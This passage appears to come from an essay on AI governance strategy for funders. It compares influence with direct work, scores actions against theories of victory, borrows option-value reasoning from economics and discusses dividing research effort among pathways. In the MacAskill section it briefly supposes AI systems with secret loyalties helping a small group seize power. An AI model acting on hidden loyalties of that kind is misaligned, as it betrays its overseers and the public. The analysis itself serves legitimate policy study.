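Direct work is worth 0.25 in every case. Influence is worth two and a half times as much when both chances are even, and about half as much when both are small. Influence is better whenever $2s(1+3q)$ is greater than 1, where $s$ is the chance that the influence survives and $q$ is the chance that the allies learn the right pathway. If the allies will learn nothing, influence needs a better than even chance of surviving, because it only adds effort to the same guess. If they are certain to learn the right pathway, any chance above one in eight is enough.

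### Time, learning and conversion

The time left affects both probabilities. For influence to survive in the model's sense, a fellow has to keep a useful post and the main decisions still have to be open. If each has a 70 percent chance, $s$ is about 0.5. If AI progress speeds up and the chance that the decisions are still open falls to 30 percent, $s$ falls to about 0.2. The fellow also has less time to learn what would help, so $q$ falls. A change of mind about timelines can therefore move someone from the best case in the table to the worst.

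Short timelines also reduce the value of direct work, an effect the model leaves out. If the verification research has an even chance of finishing in time, and unfinished research does neither good nor harm, the grant is worth 0.125, slightly less than influence in its worst case. The funder therefore has to compare how soon each grant would produce something usable, because short timelines alone don't settle the choice. A rough inspection tool in eighteen months may be a better use of the money than an excellent one in six years.

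Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, gives another reason to favour work that produces results early. He suggests weighting possible futures by how likely they are and by how much one's own work would improve them. He tentatively gives extra weight to futures in which powerful AI arrives soon, partly because fewer other people will have had time to affect them. If a fellow has fifteen years to reach a senior post, everyone else has those fifteen years too, so the fellow may not double anything. Stein-Perlman is unsure how far this reasoning holds, because wider attention to AI could amplify some kinds of work while crowding out others.

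The chance of learning which goals would help depends partly on whether anyone is studying the question. Raising $q$ by 0.1 adds 0.075 to the value of influence when $s$ is 0.5, but only 0.03 when $s$ is 0.2, so research into goals is worth more to a field whose influence is likely to last. Some questions, such as how hard alignment is, may not be settled in time however much anyone studies them.

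The model also assumes that any influence that survives can serve any pathway. In practice, a fellow at a consumer protection agency might discover that a treaty is the right goal and have no way to affect one. Even in the best case, where influence is worth 0.625, the average falls below 0.25 if the post turns out to be useful less than 40 percent of the time, and direct work is then better. The funder can roughly estimate how often such a post is useful by asking people who have held similar ones what they managed to change.

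Finally, the more confident we are in the best guess, the stronger the case for acting on it. Suppose $s$ is 0.4 and $q$ is 0.5. If the guess has a 40 percent chance of being right, influence is worth 0.5, twice as much as direct work. If the chance is 80 percent, direct work is worth 0.75 and influence 0.7.

Many projects do some of both. Engineers who spend three years on inspection methods also become people negotiators might consult, which is the benefit Dafoe expected from most governance research. Suppose the verification grant gives its engineers half as much influence as the fellowships would provide. The grant is then worth about 0.56 in the best case, compared with 0.625 for the fellowships, and 0.315 in the worst case, compared with 0.13. A funder who can't estimate the probabilities should probably look for grants like this before choosing between grants that do only one.

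### Actions that help under several theories

A planner can combine the methods by describing several theories of victory and choosing *robust actions*, which help, or at least do no harm, under most of the theories the planner still thinks possible. When no theory is clearly best, Convergence Analysis prefers robust actions because they tend to leave people with more options later, even though nobody can yet name those options. Its two examples are raising public awareness of AI risk and making AI governance organisations more capable. Both build influence, so a search for robust actions can easily lead back to working forwards.

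Neither example is automatically robust. Whether public awareness helps depends on what the public comes to believe. Stein-Perlman mentions "we need a Manhattan Project for AI" as an idea that might do harm if it spread, and a campaign about how powerful AI will become could easily spread it. That would please someone who wants a national project but not someone who wants a moratorium. A planner therefore has to check each action against each theory.

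Delaney and colleagues made this kind of check using their nine visions. They found developer cybersecurity useful under almost all of them, which was not true of a larger American lead over China. The security result makes sense because a government has reason to stop criminals from stealing a dangerous model whether it wants to halt AI, win a race or build defences.

A funder can save time by starting from the policies instead of the factual questions that divide the visions. If an objective looks good whatever the answers, the funder can support it without settling them first. But "almost all" allows for exceptions. Very strong security could prevent the mutual disruption that Threat of Sabotage relies on.

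### Scoring actions against theories

A matrix makes these comparisons explicit. The planner scores each action under each theory, then weights each score by their *credence* in that theory, meaning the probability they give to it being the one that matters. In this invented example, a positive score means the action reduces the risk of catastrophe, and a negative score means it increases that risk.

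| Action | Moratorium | Single controlled AI | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer security | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Larger US lead | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Verification | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A larger US lead scores 3 under the single controlled AI because that plan needs one project to stay ahead of all the others. It scores −1 under a moratorium because China would be less willing to stop while it was behind. With credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the lead's total is $0.3 \times (-1) + 0.3 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.0$. The totals for all three actions, under three sets of credences, are:

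| Credence in moratorium, single AI, defence | Developer security | Larger US lead | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

Security, the robust action, is the best choice only while the planner is unsure. A planner who is fairly confident in the single controlled AI should instead choose the US lead, which came last for the unsure planner.

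By the matrix's scores, the US lead beats security only if the single controlled AI is more than three times as likely as the moratorium. The probability of the defence theory doesn't affect this comparison, because both actions score 1 under it. Verification beats security only if the moratorium is more likely than not. Two colleagues who disagree about these actions can therefore discuss whether those two thresholds are met and set aside most of their other disagreements about the future.

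A planner's credences could plausibly shift from those in the top row to those in the bottom row if the planner became convinced that alignment was very hard. In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, very hard alignment usually favours a moratorium.

The scores and credences are easy to get wrong. A score of 2 has to mean the same reduction in risk in every column. The credences have to reflect what the planner expects, which is easy to confuse with what the planner hopes for. The credences here also add up to 1, which leaves no probability for a theory that nobody has thought of. The totals ignore cost, so an action that scores half as much for a tenth of the price would be the better use of money.

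A planner who doesn't trust their credences can compare how much they might regret each choice. If the single controlled AI turned out to be the right theory, security would score 1 point less than the US lead. Security never scores more than 1 point below the best choice in hindsight, while verification can score 2 points below it and the US lead 4. This comparison favours security without using any probabilities, but it gives a very unlikely theory as much weight as a likely one.

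### Twenty policies tested against five futures

*AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is a larger exercise of this kind. It started with more than forty policies for Europe and tested them against five scenarios. In *Plateau*, AI progress slows. In *Big AI*, a few companies dominate. In *Arms Race*, the United States and China compete and neglect safety. In *Diplomacy*, an accident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate. In *Takeoff*, AI systems automate the research that improves them.

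Seven CFG staff members independently rated each policy from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty. They also judged how it would perform in each scenario, said how confident they were in recommending it, and picked their ten favourite policies. CFG kept twenty policies that performed well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to high confidence and many top-ten votes. It flagged a policy as potentially controversial if at least three raters saw serious downsides in particular scenarios.

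Hiring AI experts into government did well in almost all of the five scenarios. CFG considers it essential in Takeoff and Arms Race, where officials would have to judge dangers quickly, and valuable even in Plateau. Foundational safety research did well in all five, and CFG rated it very urgent, politically feasible and fairly easy. High-security data centres, which would protect models from theft, were essential in Arms Race and Takeoff and at least useful in the rest. This supports Delaney and colleagues' finding about security, although the two groups asked different questions.

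The value of other policies depended more on the scenario. Research to protect AI models against misuse matters most in Plateau, where models that anyone can download spread widely, and is less urgent in Big AI, where restrictions already limit them. CFG calls verification technology essential in Arms Race and Diplomacy but less immediately needed in Plateau. It also warns that verification depends on buy-in from both the United States and China. They may well refuse in an arms race, so CFG's high rating there seems to assume that the hardest part, getting both countries to agree, is already done.

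The exercise gives Europe a sensible list of candidate policies, but it is weaker evidence of their robustness than the number of policies and scenarios suggests. All seven raters work for the organisation that designed the scenarios, and they may share its blind spots. CFG says that a policy can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another, but its published summaries of the twenty policies never describe any of them as harmful in any scenario. The raters may have dropped the harmful policies, or people may find it easier to imagine how a policy might help. The funder could ask one rater to argue only that each policy would do harm.

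CFG also rated the policies separately, although it insists that they work as a system. For example, its proposed "CERN for AI", an international research institution, needs computing power from another of the twenty policies. CFG warns that carrying out only part of the package may not deliver even part of the benefit. A policy isn't very robust if it needs the other nineteen to be carried out too, and CFG accepts that its method doesn't capture how the policies depend on each other.

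CFG's scenarios also describe conditions that Europe might face, whereas a theory of victory describes an outcome to aim for. CFG looked for policies that strengthen Europe's position in any future, so it recommends special zones where companies can build AI data centres quickly, which it finds valuable in all five scenarios. For someone seeking a moratorium, those zones could mean more sites to inspect and more investors who would lose money from a halt. Before adopting a list of robust policies, the funder should check what aim those policies were chosen to serve.

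### Are robust actions weak?

A common objection, which is sometimes right, is that actions everyone can support tend to achieve little. A conference that produces a statement of shared principles will offend almost nobody, and might score 0.5 under every theory in the matrix. It would be perfectly robust, but for a planner with the first set of credences, its total of 0.5 would be well below those of the other three actions. A planner who looks only for actions that nobody opposes will find many like this, so the planner also has to consider the size of the benefit.

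Popular actions may also happen without the funder. AI companies have commercial reasons to protect their models. If they would make three quarters of the improvement in security anyway, the funder's grant adds only a quarter of the benefit, and security's total falls from 1.6 to 0.4. Verification, which no company needs for its own business, would then be the better choice at 1.2. I think this is the most serious form of the problem for a small funder, which can easily spend all its money on things that larger institutions were about to do.

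However, robust actions don't have to be weak. CFG rated six of its twenty policies very urgent, and gave three of those six its highest difficulty rating: unifying Europe's capital markets, hiring AI experts, and protecting models against misuse. It rated only safety research as easy. CFG didn't score how much good each policy would do, so its results can't show that the robust policies are powerful, but they do show that robust policies can be difficult.

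The objection is strongest against a strategy made only of robust actions. A halt needs verification even if other theories have little use for verification, and a planner who always avoids specialised work will never complete any of the plans. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) avoids this mistake. It compares six possible American strategies and identifies several "no-regret" steps, but presents them only as the initial foundations of a full strategy. Convergence Analysis's fallback of committing to a few compatible theories also needs specialised work, and the planner has to check that the theories are compatible. For example, a race for a larger US lead could wreck a moratorium.

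### Working backwards to choose which influence to seek

The funder can also combine the methods by using theories of victory to decide where to build influence. To do this, it needs to know who would have to act under each theory, but not which theory is right.

| Theory | Who has to act | Influence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | The American and Chinese governments | Diplomats and inspection experts whom both sides trust |
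| Single controlled AI, built by an American project | The White House, security agencies and a leading AI company | Security officials and senior company staff |
| Defence | Research funders, legislators, health and cybersecurity agencies | Scientists and officials who control budgets |

The moratorium row is based on the agreement proposed by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but people would keep access to current, safe AI applications. Fellowships in Washington would reach only one of the two leading governments. An American funder would struggle to place anyone in Beijing, but it could pay for regular meetings between American and Chinese scientists who might later advise their governments.

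A national project would need different people. Barnett and Scher ask whether such a project could aim for one specific strategic capability, which might be much safer than building superintelligence and then deciding how to use it. They also ask which safer uses of AI could give the project an advantage without automating AI research. A security official inside the project could press for these safer approaches, but even a respected arms-control diplomat might not know that the project was deciding whether to adopt them.

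The value of influence therefore depends on which theory of victory the planner favours. Suppose, with invented figures, that a post in an American security agency has a 50 percent chance of being useful under a moratorium, 90 percent under a single controlled AI and 30 percent under defence. If the planner gives these pathways credences of 30, 30 and 40 percent respectively, the post has a 54 percent chance of being useful. If the credences change to 10, 70 and 20 percent, the chance rises to 74 percent. Someone who takes the post to keep their options open is still betting on some pathways over others, though the bet is less specialised than funding a single pathway would be.

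The post may also push its holder towards one theory. An office responsible for competing with China will ask its fellows how to extend the American lead, whatever they hoped to work on. Having worked there may then count against them elsewhere. CFG thinks Europe could help to verify an agreement because neither major power can credibly check the other, but it warns that Europe could lose this role if it seemed to take sides. An expert who has advised one government for ten years faces the same problem.

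Stein-Perlman describes a practical way to plan for particular institutions. The planner chooses an institution they might be able to affect, then works out what it could do, which of those actions would be good, what its incentives are, and how to get it to act better. The planner can also start with an important decision and ask who will make it. The most useful discoveries are actions that an institution would gladly take but wouldn't have thought of. Stein-Perlman's lists include governments nationalising companies or signing treaties, and AI companies merging, accepting an outside auditor, or promising to stop and assist another developer.

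He makes an exception for allies who have unusual abilities and tend to act on good ideas. With them, it can be better to work forwards from what they can do. For instance, a funder that already knows a respected nuclear inspector should probably ask what the inspector could achieve before drawing up an ideal list of posts.

A funder who is unsure which theory is right could reasonably start with the American government and the leading AI companies, because they matter under all three. But it should place fellows in a range of offices, such as those of arms-control negotiators, security agencies, and officials who fund defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. Before starting, each fellow could write down one proposal for the office to make under each theory. If a fellow can think of a proposal under only one theory, the funder will know that the placement depends on that theory.

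## What it is worth to keep several pathways open

A funder that places fellows with arms-control negotiators, security agencies and health officials, instead of putting all of that money into its favourite theory of victory, is paying to be able to choose between theories later. *Option value* is the extra value of being able to choose later, with more information, instead of committing now. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to measure it for decisions about land and roads, and their method shows when waiting is worthwhile.

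### Forests, factories and irreversible choices

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when someone should develop unspoilt land. An owner can preserve the land now and develop it later, once the benefits are clearer, but can't undo the development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a similar choice about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain benefit with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

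The average misleads them because it leaves out what they will learn. Let $P$ be the future benefit of preserved land and $D$ the future benefit of developed land, both uncertain today. An owner who preserves the land, learns the true values and then takes the better use can expect $E[\max(P,D)]$. An owner who settles the future use today, going by averages, can expect only $\max(E[P],E[D])$. The first amount is never smaller than the second:

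$$E[\max(P,D)] \ge \max(E[P],E[D]).$$

The difference is the option value. Environmental economists often call it *quasi-option value*, to distinguish it from an older concept that depends on people disliking risk. Fisher (1997) restates the argument in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* and admits that generations of analysts, himself included, had kept using averages despite it.

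Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Suppose, with invented figures, that a factory costs 1,000 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 100 this year. From next year the price will be 150 or 50 forever, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10 percent. The expected sales are worth 1,100 today, so under the usual rule the company should build now, for an expected gain of 100. If it waits a year, it can build only if the price has risen, gaining 650 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worth about 295 today. Waiting gives up a year of sales but avoids building a factory that would lose money.

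The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for option value: the future is uncertain, the commitment is hard to reverse, and the planner can learn something before choosing. Fisher adds that delay and learning are useful only together, because the information has to arrive while the choice is still open.

In these models, information arrives simply as time passes, but in AI governance people often have to seek it out, so keeping a pathway open usually means doing some work on it. For example, a trial at two data centres might show whether American and Chinese officials would tolerate inspectors, but three years of waiting would not.

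### Two pathways, worked through

Suppose a funder is choosing between pathway A, verification for a treaty, and pathway B, technologies that defend against AI-enabled attacks. It thinks A has a 60 percent chance of being the right pathway and B a 40 percent chance. The right one yields 100 units of safety and the wrong one yields nothing. These figures are invented. Suppose also, for now, that the funder can't switch pathways once it commits.

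Committing to pathway A today is worth 60. Keeping both pathways open lowers the payoff by 10, whatever happens later. If the funder then learns for certain which pathway is right, its payoff is always 100 before that reduction, so keeping both open is worth 90.

Certainty is unlikely, so suppose the funder instead gets a signal, such as the result of a trial inspection, that points to the right pathway 80 percent of the time. The signal can point to A correctly (probability $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$) or mistakenly, when B is right ($0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$). The chance that A is right after a signal for A is therefore

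$$P(A \mid \text{signal for A}) = \frac{0.48}{0.48+0.08} \approx 0.86.$$

A signal for B is correct with probability $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ and mistaken with probability $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$, so

$$P(B \mid \text{signal for B}) = \frac{0.32}{0.32+0.12} \approx 0.73.$$

The funder should follow the signal in both cases. It will then choose correctly 80 percent of the time ($0.48+0.32$), which is worth 80, or 70 after subtracting the cost of 10.

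If the signal is right only 60 percent of the time, a signal for B makes the two pathways equally likely, because $0.4 \times 0.6$ equals $0.6 \times 0.4$. The funder would do just as well by always choosing A, so it has paid 10 for information that cannot improve its decision and is left with 50.

| Later information | Worth before the cost | Worth after the cost | Compared with committing to A now |
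|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 90 | +30 |
| Right 80% of the time | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| Right 60% of the time | 60 | 50 | −10 |

In this example, a signal has to be right more than 60 percent of the time to be useful, and more than 70 percent of the time to justify waiting for it. A funder that was 85 percent sure of A would gain nothing from the 80 percent signal. More confident people therefore need better evidence to justify waiting, so two colleagues who agree about the quality of the evidence can still disagree about whether to wait for it.

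People also quote option values either before or after subtracting the cost of keeping the option open. The 80 percent signal adds 20 to the value of the decision, but keeping B open costs 10, which leaves 10. Fisher argued that the environmental and investment versions of option value are formally equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them. The environmental version measures the value of learning once the choice is open (20 here), and the investment version measures the net value of keeping it open (10 here). A grant application that claims an option value of 20 may therefore have left out the cost of keeping the option open.

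The calculation changes if the funder can reverse its commitment. Suppose it commits to A today, the 80 percent signal arrives anyway, and it can then switch to B at a cost of $s$. It would need to switch 44 percent of the time, so this plan is worth $80 - 0.44s$. If switching costs less than about 23, committing now and switching later beats paying 10 to keep both open. Switching probably costs less than that if the funder has hired a team on a two-year contract, but more if it has persuaded a government to commit ten years and its diplomatic credibility to one treaty.

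### When events force the choice

A crisis or a sudden advance in AI might force the funder to choose before the signal arrives. It would then pick A without having learned anything, and would already have paid the cost, leaving it with 50. If the chance of this is $f$, keeping both pathways open is worth

$$50f + 70(1-f) = 70 - 20f.$$

This is more than 60 only if $f$ is below one half. The limit rises to three quarters with perfect information, because there is more to gain from waiting, and to two thirds if an early choice would save the funder half of the cost.

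A weaker signal can be worth more if it comes sooner. Suppose the 80 percent signal has a 40 percent chance of coming too late. Waiting for it is then worth 62, while a quicker trial that is right 75 percent of the time and has a 10 percent chance of coming too late is worth 63.5. Anyone who designs research to guide a later choice should therefore ask when the decision-makers need the answer before deciding how thorough the research should be. When they need it depends on forecasts of the time left.

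### Whose options?

Keeping options open can mean different things for a research field, a government and humanity. A research field has options if it has developed several plans far enough for someone to use them. A government has options if it can act on a plan. Humanity has options if nothing irreversible has happened to it. One of these can exist without the others, so a funder should know which one it is paying for.

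The field needs more than a paper describing a plan to be able to use it. The verification pathway is open if engineers have a prototype, lawyers have draft treaty text, and someone could explain both to a negotiator next month. It closes gradually if the engineers take other jobs or new chips make the prototype obsolete. Even if the prototype is finished, a government can't use it without inspectors.

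### Governments that can act

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that governments should keep their options open by avoiding heavy regulation of AI for now while building the ability to regulate well if that becomes necessary. Their argument has four premises: transformative AI may arrive within ten years; nobody knows what it will do or how best to handle it; a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight; and the capacity for that oversight takes years to build.

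The last premise gives a reason to prepare while waiting. An agency has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and learn to handle secret information. If it starts only when the danger is obvious, it will probably finish too late. Starting earlier lowers $f$, the chance in the funder's calculation that events force uninformed officials to decide.

Most of their proposals either supply information or make it possible to use it. AI companies would report safety test results to a government agency and publish the less sensitive material. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Employees could report serious dangers without losing their jobs, even if their company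 had broken no law. Governments would also test models themselves, hire more technical staff, share findings with allies and help companies protect their models from theft. If a rival stole a model, the government would lose the option of delaying its release.

They also want rules that officials can update. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. A regulator could have changed the threshold fairly quickly, but the legislature would have had to pass another bill. An earlier draft had a more flexible definition, and legislators probably added the fixed sum to reassure small companies, since flexible rules leave businesses less certain about what will be required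 of them.

Winter and Bullock's clearest example of closing off an option is a 2025 proposal to stop American states from enforcing most AI laws, for ten years in one version. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would have been unlikely to reverse the ban or replace the state laws with a national one. Winter and Bullock eventually want a single national standard, but they want Congress to override state laws only after deciding what that standard should be.

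They also recognize that capacity can be dangerous. A regulator with new powers may find reasons to use them, and a government could use its control over AI to entrench itself. They therefore leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, even though these might be very useful in a sudden catastrophe, and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, concedes that he can't promise nobody will abuse the new powers.

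A reader of his article raised a more immediate difficulty. According to this reader, the US Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The commission polices technology companies, and it may struggle to build the expert staff that the strategy needs if its leaders can lose their jobs at any moment. The next president will also control any capacity it does build.

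### Decisions that humanity can still reverse

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes keeping civilisation's options open by delaying events that could fix its course before people know what they want. MacAskill warns that he hasn't examined the essay's ideas deeply and that many may be mistaken or harmful.

One such event is a seizure of power. This could happen if AI systems were loyal to one leader instead of an institution, if they had secret loyalties, or if a small group had sole access to AI that is good at strategy or cyberwarfare. MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and limiting what even a company's senior executives can do with its models. Winter and Bullock similarly suggest letting governments use only AI systems that refuse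 illegal orders, which would restrict governments in order to protect humanity's options.

Another possibility is a rush for resources in space. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that claimed most of it could outgrow all the others without fighting them. Governments could agree to limits that apply only once AI progress has become explosive, or once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of the Earth's. Such an agreement would require little of anyone today. But the relevant officials consider rapid expansion into space so unlikely that they don't discuss it seriously.

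MacAskill also recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after perhaps 20 years unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and those took effect four years later. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill thinks this approach suits questions that people aren't yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights to give AI systems.

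Expiry dates are less attractive for a safety agreement. As an illustration, if a halt on dangerous AI had a 90 percent chance of renewal every 20 years, it would have only a 66 percent chance of surviving four renewals ($0.9^4$). A planner could reduce this danger by letting the agreement's details expire while the halt itself continues until governments vote to lift it.

The most ambitious proposal is to slow an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, which would give people more time for every other decision. MacAskill expects American and Chinese leaders to want a slower pace if the alternative threatens their own positions, though either country might cheat if it could get ahead before the other noticed. He considers routes to a slowdown including an agreement to share the benefits, a joint international project, and a lead large enough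 for one country to slow down safely.

These routes can close options too. MacAskill acknowledges that a single project or country with a large lead might become powerful enough to rule everyone else, so he prefers versions that divide power among several companies, a coalition of democracies or the whole world. A government could also spend years building a lead so that it can slow down later, but this may make China, its best partner for slowing down, less willing to sign a treaty.

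### What waiting costs

Arrow and Fisher's landowner can wait safely because undeveloped land stays much the same. AI companies keep developing AI while governments wait, so the choices available next year may be worse. Suppose that delay reduces what the right pathway yields in the two-pathway example. With the 80 percent signal, keeping both pathways open then beats committing to A only if the right pathway still yields more than 87.5 of its original 100.

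Option value theory also doesn't specify what counts as waiting. Winter and Bullock treat strict regulation as the commitment and advise holding back, because regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist. Someone who fears extinction treats building superintelligence as the commitment, so the same reasoning supports halting its development. Much of the disagreement is about which commitment would be harder to undo. Extinction would be permanent, while legislatures can repeal a bad law, however slowly.

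Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions in democracies may not make catastrophe less likely, since authoritarian states would keep developing AI, and that advanced AI could itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. The first argument is strong against a halt by one country but much weaker if China has joined. They also think an international ban has no realistic chance in the near future, and that people who want one should support the measures Winter and Bullock propose in the meantime. That is reasonable advice as long as the measures don't replace the ban. Inspectors and secure data centres would help to enforce a halt, but they wouldn't prevent algorithms from improving to the point where a halt could no longer be enforced.

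Keeping options open also takes attention. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit, because even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted is worthwhile if it might improve the most important transition in history. Their argument works better for money than for other resources. A ministry with four people who understand AI can't assign them to twenty projects, and a minister who spends political capital on one bill has less for the next. The argument also rests on the assumption that a measure that doesn't help does no harm, although Winter and Bullock warn elsewhere against counterproductive ones.

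A small field has even less attention to spare. Suppose the funder finds a third pathway with a 5 percent chance of being right. Keeping it open would be worth at most 5, even with perfect information, so the funder should drop it if it costs more than that. Pathways can also interfere with each other. If preparing B made governments suspicious and cut A's yield by more than about a fifth, the funder would do better to commit to A immediately, even with the 80 percent signal still to come. These tests don't determine how to divide effort among the pathways that pass them.

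The last danger is that nobody ever chooses. In the calculation, a funder that pays to keep both pathways open and never commits ends up with −10, which is worse than picking either at random. Someone can always make a responsible-sounding case for waiting another year. Bullock accepts that people may disagree about when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate. Another reader of his article said that deciding when to use the capacity to act is a separate problem from building it, and a harder one.

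Winter and Bullock offer *if-then commitments* as a partial remedy. These are rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs. For example, a law could require outside approval for new models once government tests find that a model can carry out a major cyberattack unaided. Legislators would then argue about the threshold before anyone knew which company would reach it first. They could still set the threshold too high, or a company could avoid the test.

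The funder can make a similar commitment by writing down which result would make it choose B, who will judge that result and by what date. If its staff can't think of any result that would change their minds, keeping B open is worth nothing to them, and they should spend the money on A.

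## Dividing research among pathways

Once a funder has decided which pathways to keep open, it has to divide people and money among them. The basic rule is to put the next unit of effort where it adds most, given what others are already doing. The pathway most likely to be right can therefore be a poor place for the next grant if others are already doing most of what can be done there.

### Where the next unit adds most

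Suppose a funder is dividing effort among three pathways: verification research for a moratorium, defensive technology, and methods for controlling a single national AI project. Only one of them can prevent a catastrophe, and the funder thinks the chances that it is the first, second or third are 50, 30 and 20 percent. With $x$ units of effort, that pathway succeeds with probability $1-e^{-x}$. One unit gives it a 63 percent chance, two units 86 percent and three units 95 percent, so each unit adds less than the one before. All these figures are invented.

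If the whole field has three units to spend, it could divide them in several ways:

| Division | Verification | Defence | Control | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the favourite | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.475 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.632 |
| In proportion to the chances | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.657 |
| Best possible | 1.48 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.657 |

Putting all the research into verification does worst, even though verification is the pathway most likely to be right. A third unit of research on verification raises its chance of working from 86 to 95 percent, while a first unit on defence raises defence's chance from zero to 63 percent.

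To find the best division, consider a small extra amount of effort. On a pathway with probability $p$ that already has $x$ units, it adds about

$$p\,e^{-x}$$

per unit. If this number is higher for defence than for verification, moving some effort to defence improves the total. The best division is the one where no such move helps, because the number is the same everywhere (here about 0.114). Dividing effort in proportion to the chances comes so close to the best result that a planner could reasonably use it as a shortcut.

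The shortcut fails for a much smaller field. With one unit to spend, the field should put about 0.76 on verification, 0.24 on defence and nothing on control. With less than about half a unit, it should spend everything on verification. With ten units, the best division is nearly even, with 3.8 on verification, 3.3 on defence and 2.9 on control. A small field should therefore focus on fewer pathways than a large one, and anyone who recommends breadth should say how large they think the field is.

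Other people's spending matters just as much. Suppose others have already put three units into verification, and the funder has one more to give. That unit would add 0.016 to the chance of success if spent on verification, 0.126 if spent on control and 0.190 if spent on defence. The funder would have to spend about four and a half units on control and defence before verification was again as good a use of its money.

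Funders who follow the rule without coordinating can also put too much into one pathway. If five funders with one unit each notice at the same time that nobody is working on defence, and all fund it, they add 0.298 in total, compared with 0.458 if three fund defence and two fund control. To prevent this, funders need to tell each other what they plan to fund, because lists of past grants come too late.

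### When concentration wins

The calculation assumes that the first unit of effort on a pathway is the most productive, which is often false. An inspection method that misses half of a country's data centres may be useless to a treaty negotiator. If a pathway yields nothing until it has three units of effort, and follows the same curve after that, a field with only three units should put them all into verification. This yields 0.475, as before, while dividing them yields zero.

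A threshold also makes it misleading to look only at the next unit. Suppose again that verification already has three units. A single unit on defence now achieves nothing, so a funder acting alone should add to verification, for a gain of 0.016. But three funders who each put one unit into defence would together add 0.285, or 0.095 each, while the same three units on verification would add only 0.024. A funder that credits itself with a third of the result should go first if it thinks the chance that the others will follow is above about one in six. It could also promise the money on condition that the others follow, and otherwise spend it elsewhere.

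The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, studied a gentler threshold, in which progress is slow at first, speeds up once enough people work together, and then levels off. Suppose twelve researchers can work on two methods, whose chances of success are at most 50 and 30 percent, and only one of the methods can work. If six people are enough to bring a method to its maximum chance, the researchers should split evenly, for a total chance of 80 percent. If it takes all twelve, an even split gives 40 percent, while putting everyone on the better method gives 50.

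Kitcher also noticed that researchers can get stuck on one method. When everyone is working on it, a single person who leaves for another may achieve too little to make the move worthwhile, even if the community would benefit from a larger group moving. His remedy was for laboratory heads to move their whole team at once. In AI governance, a funder that can hire a team of eight for a new pathway has the same advantage over one that makes eight separate small grants.

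Some technical work on AI may have thresholds like these. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate research areas on how much they would reduce severe harm and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress. The experts rated eight areas as very important but not tractable with that much money, including securing the supply chain for AI hardware and software, protecting the keys to a model's weights, and understanding in depth how models reason. O'Brien and colleagues think such areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. The ratings don't prove that a smaller programme would be useless, but they suggest that a funder with $2 million should fund other areas or find partners.

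People who want all of a funder's money have a reason to claim that their project has a threshold. The funder can ask what they would produce with a third of the money. If they could build a prototype that somebody would use, the threshold is probably lower than they say.

### Pathways that interfere or fail together

So far, work on one pathway has not harmed the others. But pathways can conflict. A race to widen the American lead would conflict with a moratorium, and a moratorium could also take away the computing power that a national project needs.

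Suppose other people have put three units into verification, and a unit spent on defence would still add 0.190 but would also make a moratorium harder to achieve, perhaps because the defensive technology had military uses that alarmed a rival government. The unit does more harm than good if it cuts verification's chance of success by more than about 40 percent of its value. But the funder should prefer control once the cut exceeds about 13 percent, because a unit spent there adds 0.126 and, we can suppose, harms nothing.

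An organisation that works only on defence is unlikely to make this comparison, because the damage falls on somebody else's project. Funders who support both sides can see the damage more easily. Before making a grant, they can ask someone working on each of the other pathways how it could harm their work. Some conflicts are about timing or presentation, and the organisations can fix those without either giving up its plan.

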